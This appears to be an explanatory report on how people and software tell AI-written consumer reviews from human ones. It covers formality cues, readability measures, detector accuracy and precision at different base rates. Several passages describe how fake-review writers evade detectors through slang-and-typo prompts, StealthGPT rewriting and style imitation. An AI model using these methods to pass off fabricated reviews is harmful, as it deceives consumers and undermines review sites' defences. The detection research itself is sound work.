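None of these experiments changed the formality of a text while keeping everything else the same. Park, Wojdynski and colleagues (2025) came close in method in *Human Detection of AI-Generated Consumer Reviews*. They showed each participant eight mocked-up Yelp reviews and tracked eye movements. They varied whether AI had written the text, whether the text was positive, whether AI had made the images, and whether there was a product photo, but not formality. Knight and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite Yelp reviews in its own voice, which may well have made them more formal but would also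 have changed much else.

To test whether formal writing makes readers suspect AI, researchers could rewrite real reviews in a formal and a casual version, keeping the content, rating, spelling and sentence length the same. For example, "The shower did not work, which was unfortunate" could become "The shower didn't work, which was a bummer". They would then show each reader one version at random and ask whether a person or AI wrote it, without mentioning fake reviews. If readers attributed the formal versions to AI more often, formality would be the cause, even if they gave other reasons afterwards.

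## Whether AI-written reviews are in fact more formal and complex

Readers who suspect a review because it is formal are making a mistake only if formal reviews are no more likely than casual ones to come from AI. Psychologists distinguish between how much people rely on a cue and how valid it is, meaning how closely it correlates with what they are judging. People can rely on a cue that has little validity, as Meng and colleagues' participants did when they distrusted five-star reviews. They can also overlook a valid cue such as repetition, as the workers in Gârbacea and colleagues' study did when they were fooled most often by the most repetitive generators, which software caught easily.

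Even a valid cue leads to errors. If 60 out of 100 AI-written reviews are formal, and so are 30 out of 100 real ones, a reader who calls only the formal reviews AI-written will be right 65% of the time. That is better than guessing, but the reader will wrongly accuse 30 customers who write formally. The *MAiDE-up* annotators' suspicion of complex and formal reviews may have both improved their accuracy and led them to mistake some real reviews for AI-written ones.

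### Two measures of complexity

Ignat and colleagues measured complexity in two ways. The first is the analytic writing index, which uses a program called LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count) to find what percentage of a text's words belong to each of seven grammatical categories:

analytic writing = articles + prepositions − pronouns − auxiliary verbs − adverbs − conjunctions − negations

One of GPT-4's hotel reviews contains the line "Central location with easy access to public transport." It scores 25 because two of its eight words are prepositions and none belong to the subtracted categories. An invented complaint of the same length, "I didn't sleep because it was really noisy", scores about −88 because it has two pronouns, two auxiliary verbs, a conjunction, an adverb and a negation ("didn't" counts as both an auxiliary verb and a negation).

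Researchers treat a high score as a sign of complex thinking, but the line about the location isn't complex. It has no verb, while the complaint has a subordinate clause. The index is higher for texts with many nouns and few uses of "I" and "it", so it arguably measures how impersonal a text is, which is part of formality, as much as how complex it is.

The second measure is the Flesch Reading Ease score, which is higher for easier texts:

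reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

This score does not measure formality. Of the two invented reviews given earlier, the formal but simple one about a clean room scores about 86, and the slangy sentence about a lumpy bed scores about 51. Punctuation also affects the score. If a guest types four short sentences without full stops, the formula treats them as one long sentence and rates the review as harder to read.

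### What GPT-4 and the hotel guests wrote

Ignat and colleagues compared 1,000 real and 1,000 generated reviews in each of ten languages. They couldn't get LIWC word categories for six of the ten, and their software couldn't score reading ease in Chinese, Korean or Turkish. The table shows average scores for six languages. The accuracy columns, calculated from the published averages and spreads, show how often a judge would be right using only one score and the best single cut-off.

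| Language | Analytic: real | Analytic: AI | Accuracy | Reading ease: real | Reading ease: AI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11.9 | 18.6 | 71% | 66.3 | 54.6 | 60% |
| Spanish | 12.9 | 15.9 | 60% | 19.9 | 11.0 | 58% |
| French | 21.0 | 20.8 | 50% | 51.3 | 43.9 | 56% |
| Chinese | 6.2 | 6.5 | 51% | – | – | – |
| Russian | – | – | – | −8.2 | −16.8 | 56% |
| German | – | – | – | 28.2 | 27.2 | 51% |

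English has the largest gap on both measures. Ignat and colleagues report that GPT-4's reviews were significantly more analytic than real ones in English, but not in Chinese, French or Spanish. The Spanish result looks like an error. With 1,000 reviews of each kind, the three-point gap in Spanish is nearly 12 times its standard error, and it would not be significant only if the test had used fewer than about 30 reviews of each kind. GPT-4's reviews were therefore probably more analytic than real ones in two of the four languages.

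The results for reading ease are more consistent. GPT-4's reviews were harder to read than real ones in six of the seven languages with scores, including Italian and Romanian. Ignat and colleagues name German and Russian as exceptions to the pattern that generated reviews are wordier and less readable, but their figures suggest that each is only a partial exception. GPT-4's German reviews were longer than the real ones but no harder to read, while its Russian reviews were harder to read but not significantly different in length. Scores can't be compared across languages, because Flesch designed the formula for English and it gives very low scores to languages with longer words.

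GPT-4 also used a higher proportion of adjectives than the guests in eight languages. In German, the guests used a higher proportion, and in Korean there was no significant difference.

### How useful one score could be

The accuracy figures come from the signal detection model, with the score itself as the impression that the judge gets from each review. In English, the analytic averages are 6.7 points apart and the typical standard deviation is about 6.0, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. If the scores form two bell curves of equal width, the best cut-off is halfway between the averages, and

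accuracy = Φ(d′ / 2)

where Φ turns a position on the standard bell curve back into a percentage. For a d′ of 1.1 this gives 71%. For reading ease, the gap is 11.7 points and the typical standard deviation is about 24, so d′ is only 0.49 and accuracy is 60%.

A reader who judged analytic style perfectly could therefore have done about as well on the English reviews as the *MAiDE-up* annotators did across all languages, where they were right 71.5% of the time. But this reader would have mistaken about 31% of the real reviews for AI-written ones, because many guests write in an analytic style too.

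Ignat and colleagues' classifiers were only 53% to 54% accurate with the analytic scores alone, but this is consistent with the 71%. In the six languages without these scores, every review had the same average filled in, so the classifiers could do no better than chance. Averaging 50% for those six languages with the table's figures for the other four gives about 53%, which nearly matches the classifiers' accuracy. Their poor results are therefore little evidence of how useful analytic style is in English.

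Assuming equal spread makes little difference to the analytic result, but it matters for reading ease. Real English reviews had a standard deviation of 29 points and GPT-4's only 17, in line with Giorgi and colleagues' finding that ChatGPT's hotel reviews vary less than human ones. Because human reviews vary more, they make up most of the very easy and very hard ones. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, the best strategy is to call a review AI-written when its score is between about 24 and 73, and human otherwise. This would be right about 65% of the time.

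On this calculation, only 4% of GPT-4's English reviews score below 24, compared with 7% of the guests' reviews. So although GPT-4's reviews are harder to read on average, the hardest reviews are more likely to be human. Real scores don't follow a bell curve exactly, and some of the low-scoring guests may have left out their full stops. But a reader who becomes more suspicious the harder a review is to read may be most suspicious of reviews that people wrote.

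### Other models and other platforms

Markowitz and colleagues found something similar to the English result outside Booking.com. They compared ChatGPT's hotel reviews with the Chicago ones and, according to Giorgi and colleagues, found that the AI text was more analytic, harder to read and more emotionally positive, and had more adjectives. This comparison is quite different from the one in *MAiDE-up*, because the Chicago reviews were all positive and half were by people inventing a stay. Giorgi and colleagues also mention research that found AI's writing less analytic than people's in chat conversations, so the style may depend on what people ask a model to write.

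The most direct evidence about formality comes from short restaurant reviews. In *ChatGPT or Human?*, Mitrović, Andreoletti and Ayoub (2023) trained a classifier to distinguish customers' reviews from ChatGPT's, then used a method called SHAP to estimate how much each word moved its prediction towards ChatGPT or a person. Words such as "waitstaff" and "knowledgeable" pointed to ChatGPT, while "we", "hate" and "sucks" pointed to a person. The researchers describe ChatGPT's language as very formal, polite and impersonal, noting that it used words such as "noteworthy", avoided slang and irony, and never wrote "&" for "and".

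They based this description on reading the texts and a selection of the classifier's explanations, without counting how often each feature occurred. Their claim that ChatGPT avoids personal pronouns is too strong, since several of the ChatGPT reviews they print use "I" or "my", including one that begins "I had a great experience at this restaurant!"

The researchers also asked ChatGPT to rephrase 1,000 real reviews, and some became more formal without becoming more complex. For example, one customer recommended a restaurant to people with "a huge belly and hankering for sushi", which ChatGPT changed to "a big appetite and a desire for sushi".

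Formality and complexity often increase together. *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing* (2026) cites several studies in which language models used more nominalizations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "operation" from "operate") than people did. In a hotel review, "the provision of breakfast was inconsistent" is more formal and complex than "they didn't always serve breakfast". The paper also cites earlier findings that models use longer words and more passive verbs, while people use more phrases that express how sure they are. Most of this research concerns other kinds of writing, such as essays, so it doesn't show how large the difference is in reviews.

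More recent models have been tested on reviews by Schäfer, Mofreh and Steinebach (2026), in *Ghostwriters of the Marketplace*.

Researchers had six models from 2024 and 2025, including versions of GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3, write nearly 79,000 reviews of businesses on Google Maps. The models wrote each review from a short summary of a real one, and many prompts asked them to sound emotional or human. The researchers then compared the generated reviews with real reviews from before 2018 on 200 features of style.

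The ten largest differences all concerned variety of vocabulary, punctuation or adjectives, with the AI-written reviews higher on each. None was in readability, but the AI-written reviews could still have been much harder to read than the real ones, since even the tenth difference was 1.5 standard deviations, more than the analytic gap in *MAiDE-up*. The list suggests that readers had stronger cues available than complexity. But some of these differences may only reflect length, because a longer review usually has more punctuation marks and more different words.

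### Removing the cue with a prompt

All these measurements describe what models wrote for particular prompts, and a cheat can choose a different one. Take two invented versions of the same opinion:

> The room was spacious and well-appointed, though the breakfast offerings could be more varied.

> Room was huge. Breakfast kinda boring tho.

The first has a reading ease of about 60 and the second about 82. In *MAiDE-up*, GPT-4's English reviews averaged 55 and the guests' averaged 66, so asking for short sentences and slang can easily close or even reverse that gap. Slang alone would make a review less formal but not necessarily simpler.

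Schäfer and colleagues' data include a test of this. For about 27,000 of the reviews, they asked the model twice to make its first attempt more human, with spelling and grammar mistakes and some inconsistent punctuation. The finished reviews scored lower on readability formulas than reviews from a single prompt. Four of the five formulas give lower scores to easier text, so the reviews probably became simpler, although the researchers don't state the direction for each formula.

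Publishing the linguistic signs of fake reviews can help cheats avoid them. In 2017, Banerjee and colleagues turned such signs into guidelines for consumers. Meng and colleagues point out that a cheat could tell a model to avoid the signs on that list, and their own prompt for o1 worked in a similar way.

### When honest customers use AI

People who post fake reviews can make AI-written ones more casual, and honest customers who use AI can make genuine reviews more formal. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) studied how models change people's writing when they edit it. They took 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, along with experts' feedback on them, and asked three models to revise the essays. They could then compare the models' revisions with the students' own revisions.

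The students made small changes in many directions, while the models made large changes in much the same direction, even when asked to correct only the grammar. The models often removed colloquial phrases and anecdotes. When one student wrote that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars", a model asked to fix the grammar deleted "perhaps". *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found a related change in scientific writing, where text paraphrased by a model had fewer common function words and was therefore denser. A guest who asks a model for help with spelling may therefore get back a review that sounds more like AI.

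Essays and scientific papers are more formal than reviews, but there is also evidence from hotel reviews. Gu and Spann (2025), in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Consumer Reviews*, used Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT in April 2023 as a natural experiment. They compared Tripadvisor reviews of hotels in Italy with reviews of hotels in Germany and France, where ChatGPT remained available. If reviews in all three countries would otherwise have followed the same trend, any change in Italy alone is probably due to the ban. This early version of the study measured only the number of reviews, and found that access to ChatGPT increased the number written on desktop computers.

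The full article appeared in the *International Journal of Research in Marketing* in June 2026. According to Science Says' *AI-written reviews are more extreme* (2026), a newsletter summary, the article covers 117,816 reviews of 4,909 hotels. Access to ChatGPT increased the number of reviews by 2% and their length by 9%, and made one- and two-star reviews more negative and subjective.

The extra reviews alone can't explain the extra length, because they would have had to be more than five times as long as the others to raise the average by 9%. So people who would have posted a review anyway must have written longer ones with ChatGPT's help. Five months after its release, only some reviewers can have been using it, so the effect on their reviews was probably much larger than 9%. If one reviewer in ten used it, for example, those reviews would have had to be nearly twice as long. The study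 doesn't show how many of these reviewers were honest, but there is no reason to think most of them were dishonest.

These results don't show that ChatGPT made reviews more complex. The newsletter says that AI writes longer and more complex sentences, but only to explain the results. The finding about subjective language even goes against the idea that AI makes reviews impersonal. The newsletter gives "I didn't like the breakfast" as an example of a subjective complaint and a description of what the hotel served as an objective one. Perhaps ChatGPT sounds detached when it invents an experience but amplifies the feelings of a guest who is really annoyed. That would fit Abdulhai and colleagues' finding that models roughly doubled the amount of both positive and negative language in the essays.

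AI can also make reviews more complex without writing any of the text. In April 2023, Yelp began showing restaurant reviewers the words "Food", "Service" and "Ambiance", and ticking off each topic as they covered it. *AI in the Pen* (Wang, Liang and Wei, 2025) analysed about 1.56 million reviews from 2022 and 2023 and estimates that this change made reviews 4.8% longer, more complex and less readable, and that they received 3.7% fewer helpful votes. The paper measured complexity by entropy, which is higher when a text is less predictable, so the increase may partly reflect the wider range of topics. ChatGPT was spreading at the same time, but the researchers still found these effects when they compared Yelp reviews with Google reviews of the same restaurants, which ChatGPT could also have affected.

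A reader who only wants to know whether AI wrote a review is right to suspect polished writing. But formality becomes a less reliable sign of an invented experience as more honest customers use AI. The best cut-off on the analytic index classifies about 74% of GPT-4's English reviews and 31% of real ones as AI-written. If half of all honest guests had AI polish their reviews, and the polished reviews scored like GPT-4's, the same cut-off would classify about 53% of honest reviews as AI-written. Its accuracy at separating invented stays from real ones would fall from 71% to 61%.

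Polished reviews probably wouldn't change that much, because they keep some of the customer's wording. The classifier in *ChatGPT or Human?* was 98% accurate on reviews that ChatGPT wrote from scratch but only 79% accurate on rephrased ones. But the calculation assumes that cheats don't try to disguise their reviews. If they ask AI for slang and typos while honest guests ask it for better grammar, a formal review could become more likely than a casual one to describe a real stay.

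## How automated detectors compare with people

Detection software can learn from thousands of reviews and check each new one for hundreds of cues, so it can use differences too faint for a reader to notice. But detectors vary in accuracy at least as much as people do. Some make almost no mistakes on short reviews, while others do worse than guessing.

### How detectors work

To build a trained classifier, researchers collect and label reviews they know to be human-written or AI-written, then turn each one into numbers, such as counts of particular words. A learning program adjusts the weight given to each number until the classifier's answers match the labels as closely as possible. The classifier then gives each new review a score, usually from 0 to 1, and labels the review AI-written if the score is above a cut-off.

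Loke and GC (2025), in *Detecting AI-Generated Reviews for Corporate Reputation Management*, trained a classifier on 1,500 Amazon reviews from before ChatGPT and 1,500 that ChatGPT wrote. To generate each ChatGPT review, they gave it the first 20 words of a real review and asked it to complete the rest with the same sentiment and length. The classifier was 98.5% accurate.

Companies also sell detectors that are supposed to work on any text, such as Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai. These are mostly classifiers too, but their makers train them on much more varied material. According to *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), Pangram's developers pair human texts with closely matching AI-written ones, which makes it harder for the classifier to rely on differences in subject or length. They also use "negative mining", in which they look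 for human texts that the detector wrongly flags and train it further on those.

Some free detectors measure how predictable a text is instead. After "the staff were very", the word "friendly" is much more likely than "Belgian". A language model can calculate the probability *p* of each word given the words before it, and the detector averages the logarithms over all *n* words:

predictability = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

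Language models tend to choose likely words, so the detector treats a high average as a sign of AI.

The simplest method is to ask a chatbot whether a text is AI-written. *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a comparison of detectors, used prompts including "Was this text generated by an AI language model?" The researchers also told one model that AI-generated text is very common, even when it looks short and conversational. An instruction like that can make a model answer "AI" more often without making it better at distinguishing AI text from human text.

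### Classifiers trained on reviews

The highest score on reviews, an F1 of 99.98%, comes from the classifier that Schäfer and colleagues trained on their Google Maps reviews. They started with RoBERTa, an English-language relative of the model that was 94.8% accurate in *MAiDE-up*. They trained it on 70% of their human and AI-written reviews, used another 15% to choose the best version, and tested that version on the remaining 15%.

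No review appeared in both training and test, but all the AI-written reviews came from the same six models and the same 50 prompts. This kind of test overstates how well a classifier would work on reviews from other sources. One prompt, for example, told the models to use phrases such as "It made me feel..." and to ask readers "Can you imagine how it feels to...?" A classifier that relied on those phrases would do well on the test but would miss fake reviews generated with a different prompt. The same problem affects the *MAiDE-up* classifiers, and it is worse for Loke and GC's, because they used only one form of request.

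Schäfer and colleagues then gave the same prompts to three models that the classifier had never seen, including Grok 4. The classifier's F1 on new Google reviews was 99.9% for reviews of 100 to 300 words and 99.4% for reviews of 20 to 100 words. So a new model made almost no difference when the prompts stayed the same. The researchers suspect that the classifier relied on traces of the prompts.

It did much worse on RAID, a public collection of human and AI-written texts, where its F1 was 30% on Reddit posts, 36% on news and 41% on film reviews. These scores exaggerate the failure because they average the F1 for the label "human" with the F1 for the label "AI". RAID contains so few human texts that mislabeling even a modest share of the AI texts as human sharply lowers the F1 for "human".

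The researchers also publish scores for each model's texts separately, but these need converting. When every text in a group is AI-written, the F1 for "human" is zero as soon as the classifier makes one mistake, so the average can't be above 50%. If the classifier labels a share *r* correctly, the published score is r / (1 + r). Schäfer and colleagues seem to have overlooked this, because they write that their classifier recognised only about half of the human reviews in their own test set. That would be impossible with an overall F1 of 99.98%, and the converted figure is above 99.9%. For RAID's film reviews, the conversion gives these results:

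| Who wrote the film reviews | Labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| People | 88% |
| ChatGPT and GPT-4 | 100% |
| Llama and Mistral chat models | 99% or more |
| GPT-3 | 24% |
| GPT-2 | 5% |

The classifier therefore failed mostly on models that few people would now use to write reviews. Schäfer and colleagues conclude that the kind of text matters more than the model. The kind of text evidently matters, since the classifier detected only 72% of GPT-4's Reddit posts, but the model made a very large difference on film reviews.

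A false alarm rate of 12% on human film reviews would still be far too high for a review site. Classifiers trained on other kinds of text did even worse on Google reviews. By the same conversion, one trained on film reviews wrongly flagged about 56% of the real reviews, and one trained on news flagged all of them.

### Commercial detectors on short reviews

Early commercial detectors did badly on reviews. Copyleaks, one of the detectors Kovács tested in *The Turing test of online reviews*, labelled all 102 reviews as human, according to Romance Scams Now's *No Product Reviews Can Be Trusted* (2024). ABC News' *The internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?* reports a possible explanation from the study, that reviews are often short and some detectors may misclassify short texts.

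Newer detectors are far better. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial services and a free classifier trained on GPT-2's output. Their human texts, all from before 2020, included 200 Amazon reviews averaging 80 words and 100 restaurant reviews averaging 133 words. Four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, each wrote a matching version of every text. The ranges below show how the share of AI-written reviews that the detectors missed varied across the four models.

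| Detector | Real Amazon reviews flagged | AI-written Amazon reviews missed | Real restaurant reviews flagged | AI-written restaurant reviews missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.5% | 0–0.5% | 0.8% | 0–2% |
| Originality.ai | 1.7% | 0–1.6% | 2.2% | 0–4.5% |
| GPTZero | 2.4% | 0.5–5% | 1.0% | 2–7% |
| Free classifier | 31% | 26–51% | 52% | 17–33% |

GPTZero's worst result on Amazon reviews is equivalent to a d′ of about 3.6, compared with 1.16 for the *MAiDE-up* annotators and 0.04 for Meng and colleagues' participants. Only expert readers do comparably well. For example, the majority verdict of five experts in Russell and colleagues' study was right on 299 of 300 articles.

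However, these figures are probably somewhat too good. Jabarian and Imas chose each detector's cut-off after seeing the results, to maximize the gap between the detection rate and the false alarm rate. For Pangram, this meant flagging any Amazon review that scored above 0.008 and any restaurant review above 0.002. With a more conventional cut-off of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the 1,992 human texts, but it must have missed more of the AI-written reviews. AI-written restaurant reviews scored 0.80 to 0.89 higher on average than real ones. If most of Pangram's scores were close to 0 or 1, it would have missed roughly 10% to 20% of the AI-written restaurant reviews at that cut-off.

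The samples of reviews are also small. Pangram wrongly flagged one of 200 human Amazon reviews, a rate of 0.5%, but the true rate could be nearly 3%. On texts under 50 words, the typical length of a *MAiDE-up* review, Pangram flagged 1.9% of human Amazon reviews and 2.5% of human restaurant reviews. GPTZero flagged about 3% of each and missed considerably more AI-written texts than Pangram. Originality.ai rejected some of these texts as too short.

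The comparison with consumers is uneven too, because Jabarian and Imas didn't ask the models for slang or typos. The AI-written Amazon reviews averaged a reading level between grade 9.6 and grade 14.1, depending on the model, while the human ones averaged grade 7.4. Readers might also have done better on reviews like these than on the ones o1 wrote for Meng and colleagues.

Jabarian and Imas ran all the AI-written passages through StealthGPT, a service that rewrites text to evade detection. GPTZero then missed about half or more in most categories, and Originality.ai missed up to 21% of the shorter texts. Pangram still caught nearly all the long passages and missed only a few more of the short ones.

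Epoch AI, a research group, tested another way of disguising AI text against the June 2026 versions of the three services. It showed newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, five passages by a well-known writer and asked them to write in the same style. Pangram missed 10% of the imitations, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. With simple prompts, no detector missed more than 1%. The passages were about 500 words long, so detectors might miss more imitations of short reviews.

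Models are still poor at imitating a particular reviewer. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro was the best of the models tested, but even with a detailed prompt, only 36% of its reviews matched the style of the person it was imitating. A fake review is easier to produce because it only has to sound like it came from some customer.

### Asking a language model

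Chatbots also failed to reliably tell real from fake among the 50 Amazon reviews that 288 people had been unable to tell apart. In their second study, Meng and colleagues tested seven leading models from early 2025 on these reviews, including o1, which had written the fakes. They asked each model about each review three times, in separate sessions, and gave it the same product information that people had seen, except for the pictures.

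The paper lists accuracies from 35.6% to 50%. The lowest figure, for Google's Gemma 3, looks like a mistake in the table, since the model's separate results for real and fake reviews imply an accuracy of 43%. DeepSeek-R1's results imply about 35%, so the range is still roughly right.

| Judge | AI-written reviews caught | Real reviews called AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| 288 people | 35.8% | 34.2% |
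| ChatGPT o1 | 1.3% | 0% |
| Grok-3 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31% | 61% |
| Average of all seven models | 9% | 17% |

Most of the models strongly favored the answer "real", and Grok-3 gave it every time. That bias alone would produce 50% accuracy, but the models averaged 46%, so they were slightly worse than chance at telling the reviews apart (d′ of about −0.4 on the pooled figures).

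Meng and colleagues' third study suggests why. The models' accuracy rose with length for real reviews (a correlation of 0.85) and fell with length for fakes (−0.47). The models evidently treated length as a sign that a review was real, which caused errors because the fakes were on average nearly twice as long as the real reviews. They were also more likely to call a review real if it had long sentences, which is the opposite of the belief that complex reviews come from machines.

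Newer models are better at this. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, a paper from November 2026, reports that leading models can now identify AI writing from a single document when simply asked, and that they rarely mistake fully human documents for AI. Grok-3 made no such mistakes in Meng and colleagues' test, so the improvement is in recognising AI-written text. Pangram 4.1, which the researchers tested for comparison, had no false alarms and caught 96.7% of fully AI-written documents. Meng and colleagues' conclusion that language models can't detect AI-written reviews should therefore not be applied to current models without a new test.

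### Whether software mistakes formal writing for AI

Some detectors also mistake formal human writing for machine writing, as the *MAiDE-up* annotators reportedly did. In *Amplifying, Not Learning*, Smirnov (2026) tested a classifier built on a language model called ELECTRA. With its default cut-off, it flagged as AI-written 70% of formal student essays by native English speakers and 33.5% of *New York Times* articles. A stricter cut-off reduced the rate for essays to 5.5% and still caught 90% of AI-written text of the kind it was trained on. But to catch 90% of the text from models it had not trained on, the classifier had to flag 69% of formal human writing.

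Smirnov's explanation is that classifiers like this respond mainly to how predictable a text is, even if nobody designed them to. An ideal detector would compare how likely an AI is to produce a text with how likely a person is to produce it:

p(text | AI) / p(text | human)

A detector that relies on predictability in effect uses only the numerator of this fraction. Polished prose is predictable to a language model because it follows conventions, but careful human writers also produce it often. Without the denominator, the detector counts predictability as evidence of AI and doesn't account for how often people write this way.

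Several experiments support the view that detectors respond more to predictability than to formality. When Smirnov made a model choose less likely words, 86 of 100 texts that the classifier had previously caught passed as human. Correcting the grammar in essays by non-native speakers raised their detector scores by 0.15 to 0.21 on a 0-to-1 scale. When Smirnov varied predictability and formality separately, predictability had 2.6 to 8.6 times as much effect as formality, depending on the detector. The classifier also flagged 72% of a set of scripted dialogue, which is usually informal but quite predictable.

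People also seem to suspect formal writing, but they react to the wording itself rather than to how predictable it is. A reader and a predictability-based detector might both flag "The staff were courteous and the room was clean." They should differ on unusual words, because Russell and colleagues' non-experts took any fancy word as a sign of AI, while a rare word makes a text less predictable and so should lower a detector's score. A casual cliché such as "Great place, will be back!" could seem human to a reader but be flagged by a detector.

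Other results show that software can also be biased against informal writing. Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025), in *BAID*, ran four free detectors on 820 pairs of human-written sentences, one in "GenZ" slang and the other in standard English:

| Detector | Slang sentences flagged | Standard sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Desklib | 88% | 59% |
| E5-small | 96% | 45% |
| Radar | 96% | 70% |
| ZipPy | 1% | 3% |

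ZipPy's low false-positive rates don't show that it is accurate, because it also labelled most of the AI-written sentences as human. The other three detectors flagged slang as AI-written more often than standard English. E5-small flagged human-written slang more often than AI-written slang, almost none of which it flagged.

This seems to contradict Smirnov's findings, but the studies used very different texts. A single sentence gives a detector little evidence, and slang may be unlike anything in its training data. Smirnov also found that text becomes suspicious again when it is extremely unpredictable, such as when it has been heavily corrupted. Customer reviews fall somewhere between a slang sentence and a formal essay, so neither study shows which customers' reviews these detectors would wrongly flag most often.

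Smirnov argues that the bias against formal writing is built into this way of detecting AI, and that no training method in the study removed it without making the detector worse on text from new models. The best commercial services seem to mostly avoid it. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 165 passages of scientific writing, and Originality.ai flagged one. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 200 human texts, which included research abstracts, Wikipedia pages and news. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), both services rarely labeled application essays from before ChatGPT "AI", though applicants presumably wrote them with great care.

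These results are compatible with Smirnov's mechanism. The only remedy Smirnov found was to train a detector on labelled examples of formal human writing, and Pangram's developers do something similar when they retrain their detector on human texts it has wrongly flagged. But the choice of detector matters a great deal. When the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, tested detectors on human writing, some identified every text as human and others got every one wrong, according to The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing*.

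Some services also label texts "mixed" when they judge them to be partly AI-written. In the study of admissions essays, false alarms became much more common when the researchers counted "mixed" as AI. A review site that wanted to catch AI-polished reviews as well as invented ones would have to rely on this less dependable label.

### How often an accusation is right

Precision, the share of accusations that are right, falls when AI-written reviews are rare. Suppose that they make up 5% of the total. Out of 1,000 reviews, 50 are then AI-written and 950 are real. A reader who catches 64% of the AI-written reviews and wrongly flags 21% of the real ones, as the *MAiDE-up* annotators may have done, would correctly flag 32 reviews and wrongly flag about 200. Only 14% of the accusations would be right. (On the other possible reconstruction of their answers, the figure is 10%.)

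A detector that is 94.8% accurate on both kinds of review would correctly flag about 47 and wrongly flag about 49, so about half of its accusations would be right. In general,

precision = b × D / (b × D + (1 − b) × F)

where *b* is the share of reviews that are AI-written, *D* is the detection rate and *F* is the false alarm rate.

Nobody knows *b* for any large site. Tripadvisor's figure of 0.7% leaves out any reviews it failed to detect. Loke and GC estimated that almost 10% of a sample of Amazon reviews from December 2022 to July 2023 were AI-generated, but some of those may have been false alarms, because they trained their classifier on much older human reviews. The table shows how much the answer depends on *b*. For GPTZero and Pangram, it uses their highest miss rates on Amazon reviews in Jabarian and Imas's test.

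| Judge | Accusations right if 1% are AI-written | If 5% are | If 10% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues' participants | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| *MAiDE-up* annotators | 3% | 14% | 25% |
| Classifier with 94.8% accuracy | 16% | 49% | 67% |
| GPTZero | 29% | 68% | 82% |
| Pangram | 67% | 91% | 96% |

Meng and colleagues' participants would be right no more often than if they had flagged reviews at random. If only 1% of reviews were AI-written, even Pangram would be wrong about one in three of the reviews it flagged. At the 1.9% false alarm rate it had on very short Amazon reviews, it would be wrong about two in three.

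Review sites can improve these odds with information that readers don't have, such as how often an account posts and whether it bought the product. If a site used such records to select a group of reviews that was 30% AI-written, 89% of the reviews flagged by the classifier with 94.8% accuracy would be AI-written, compared with 57% of those flagged by readers as good as the *MAiDE-up* annotators.
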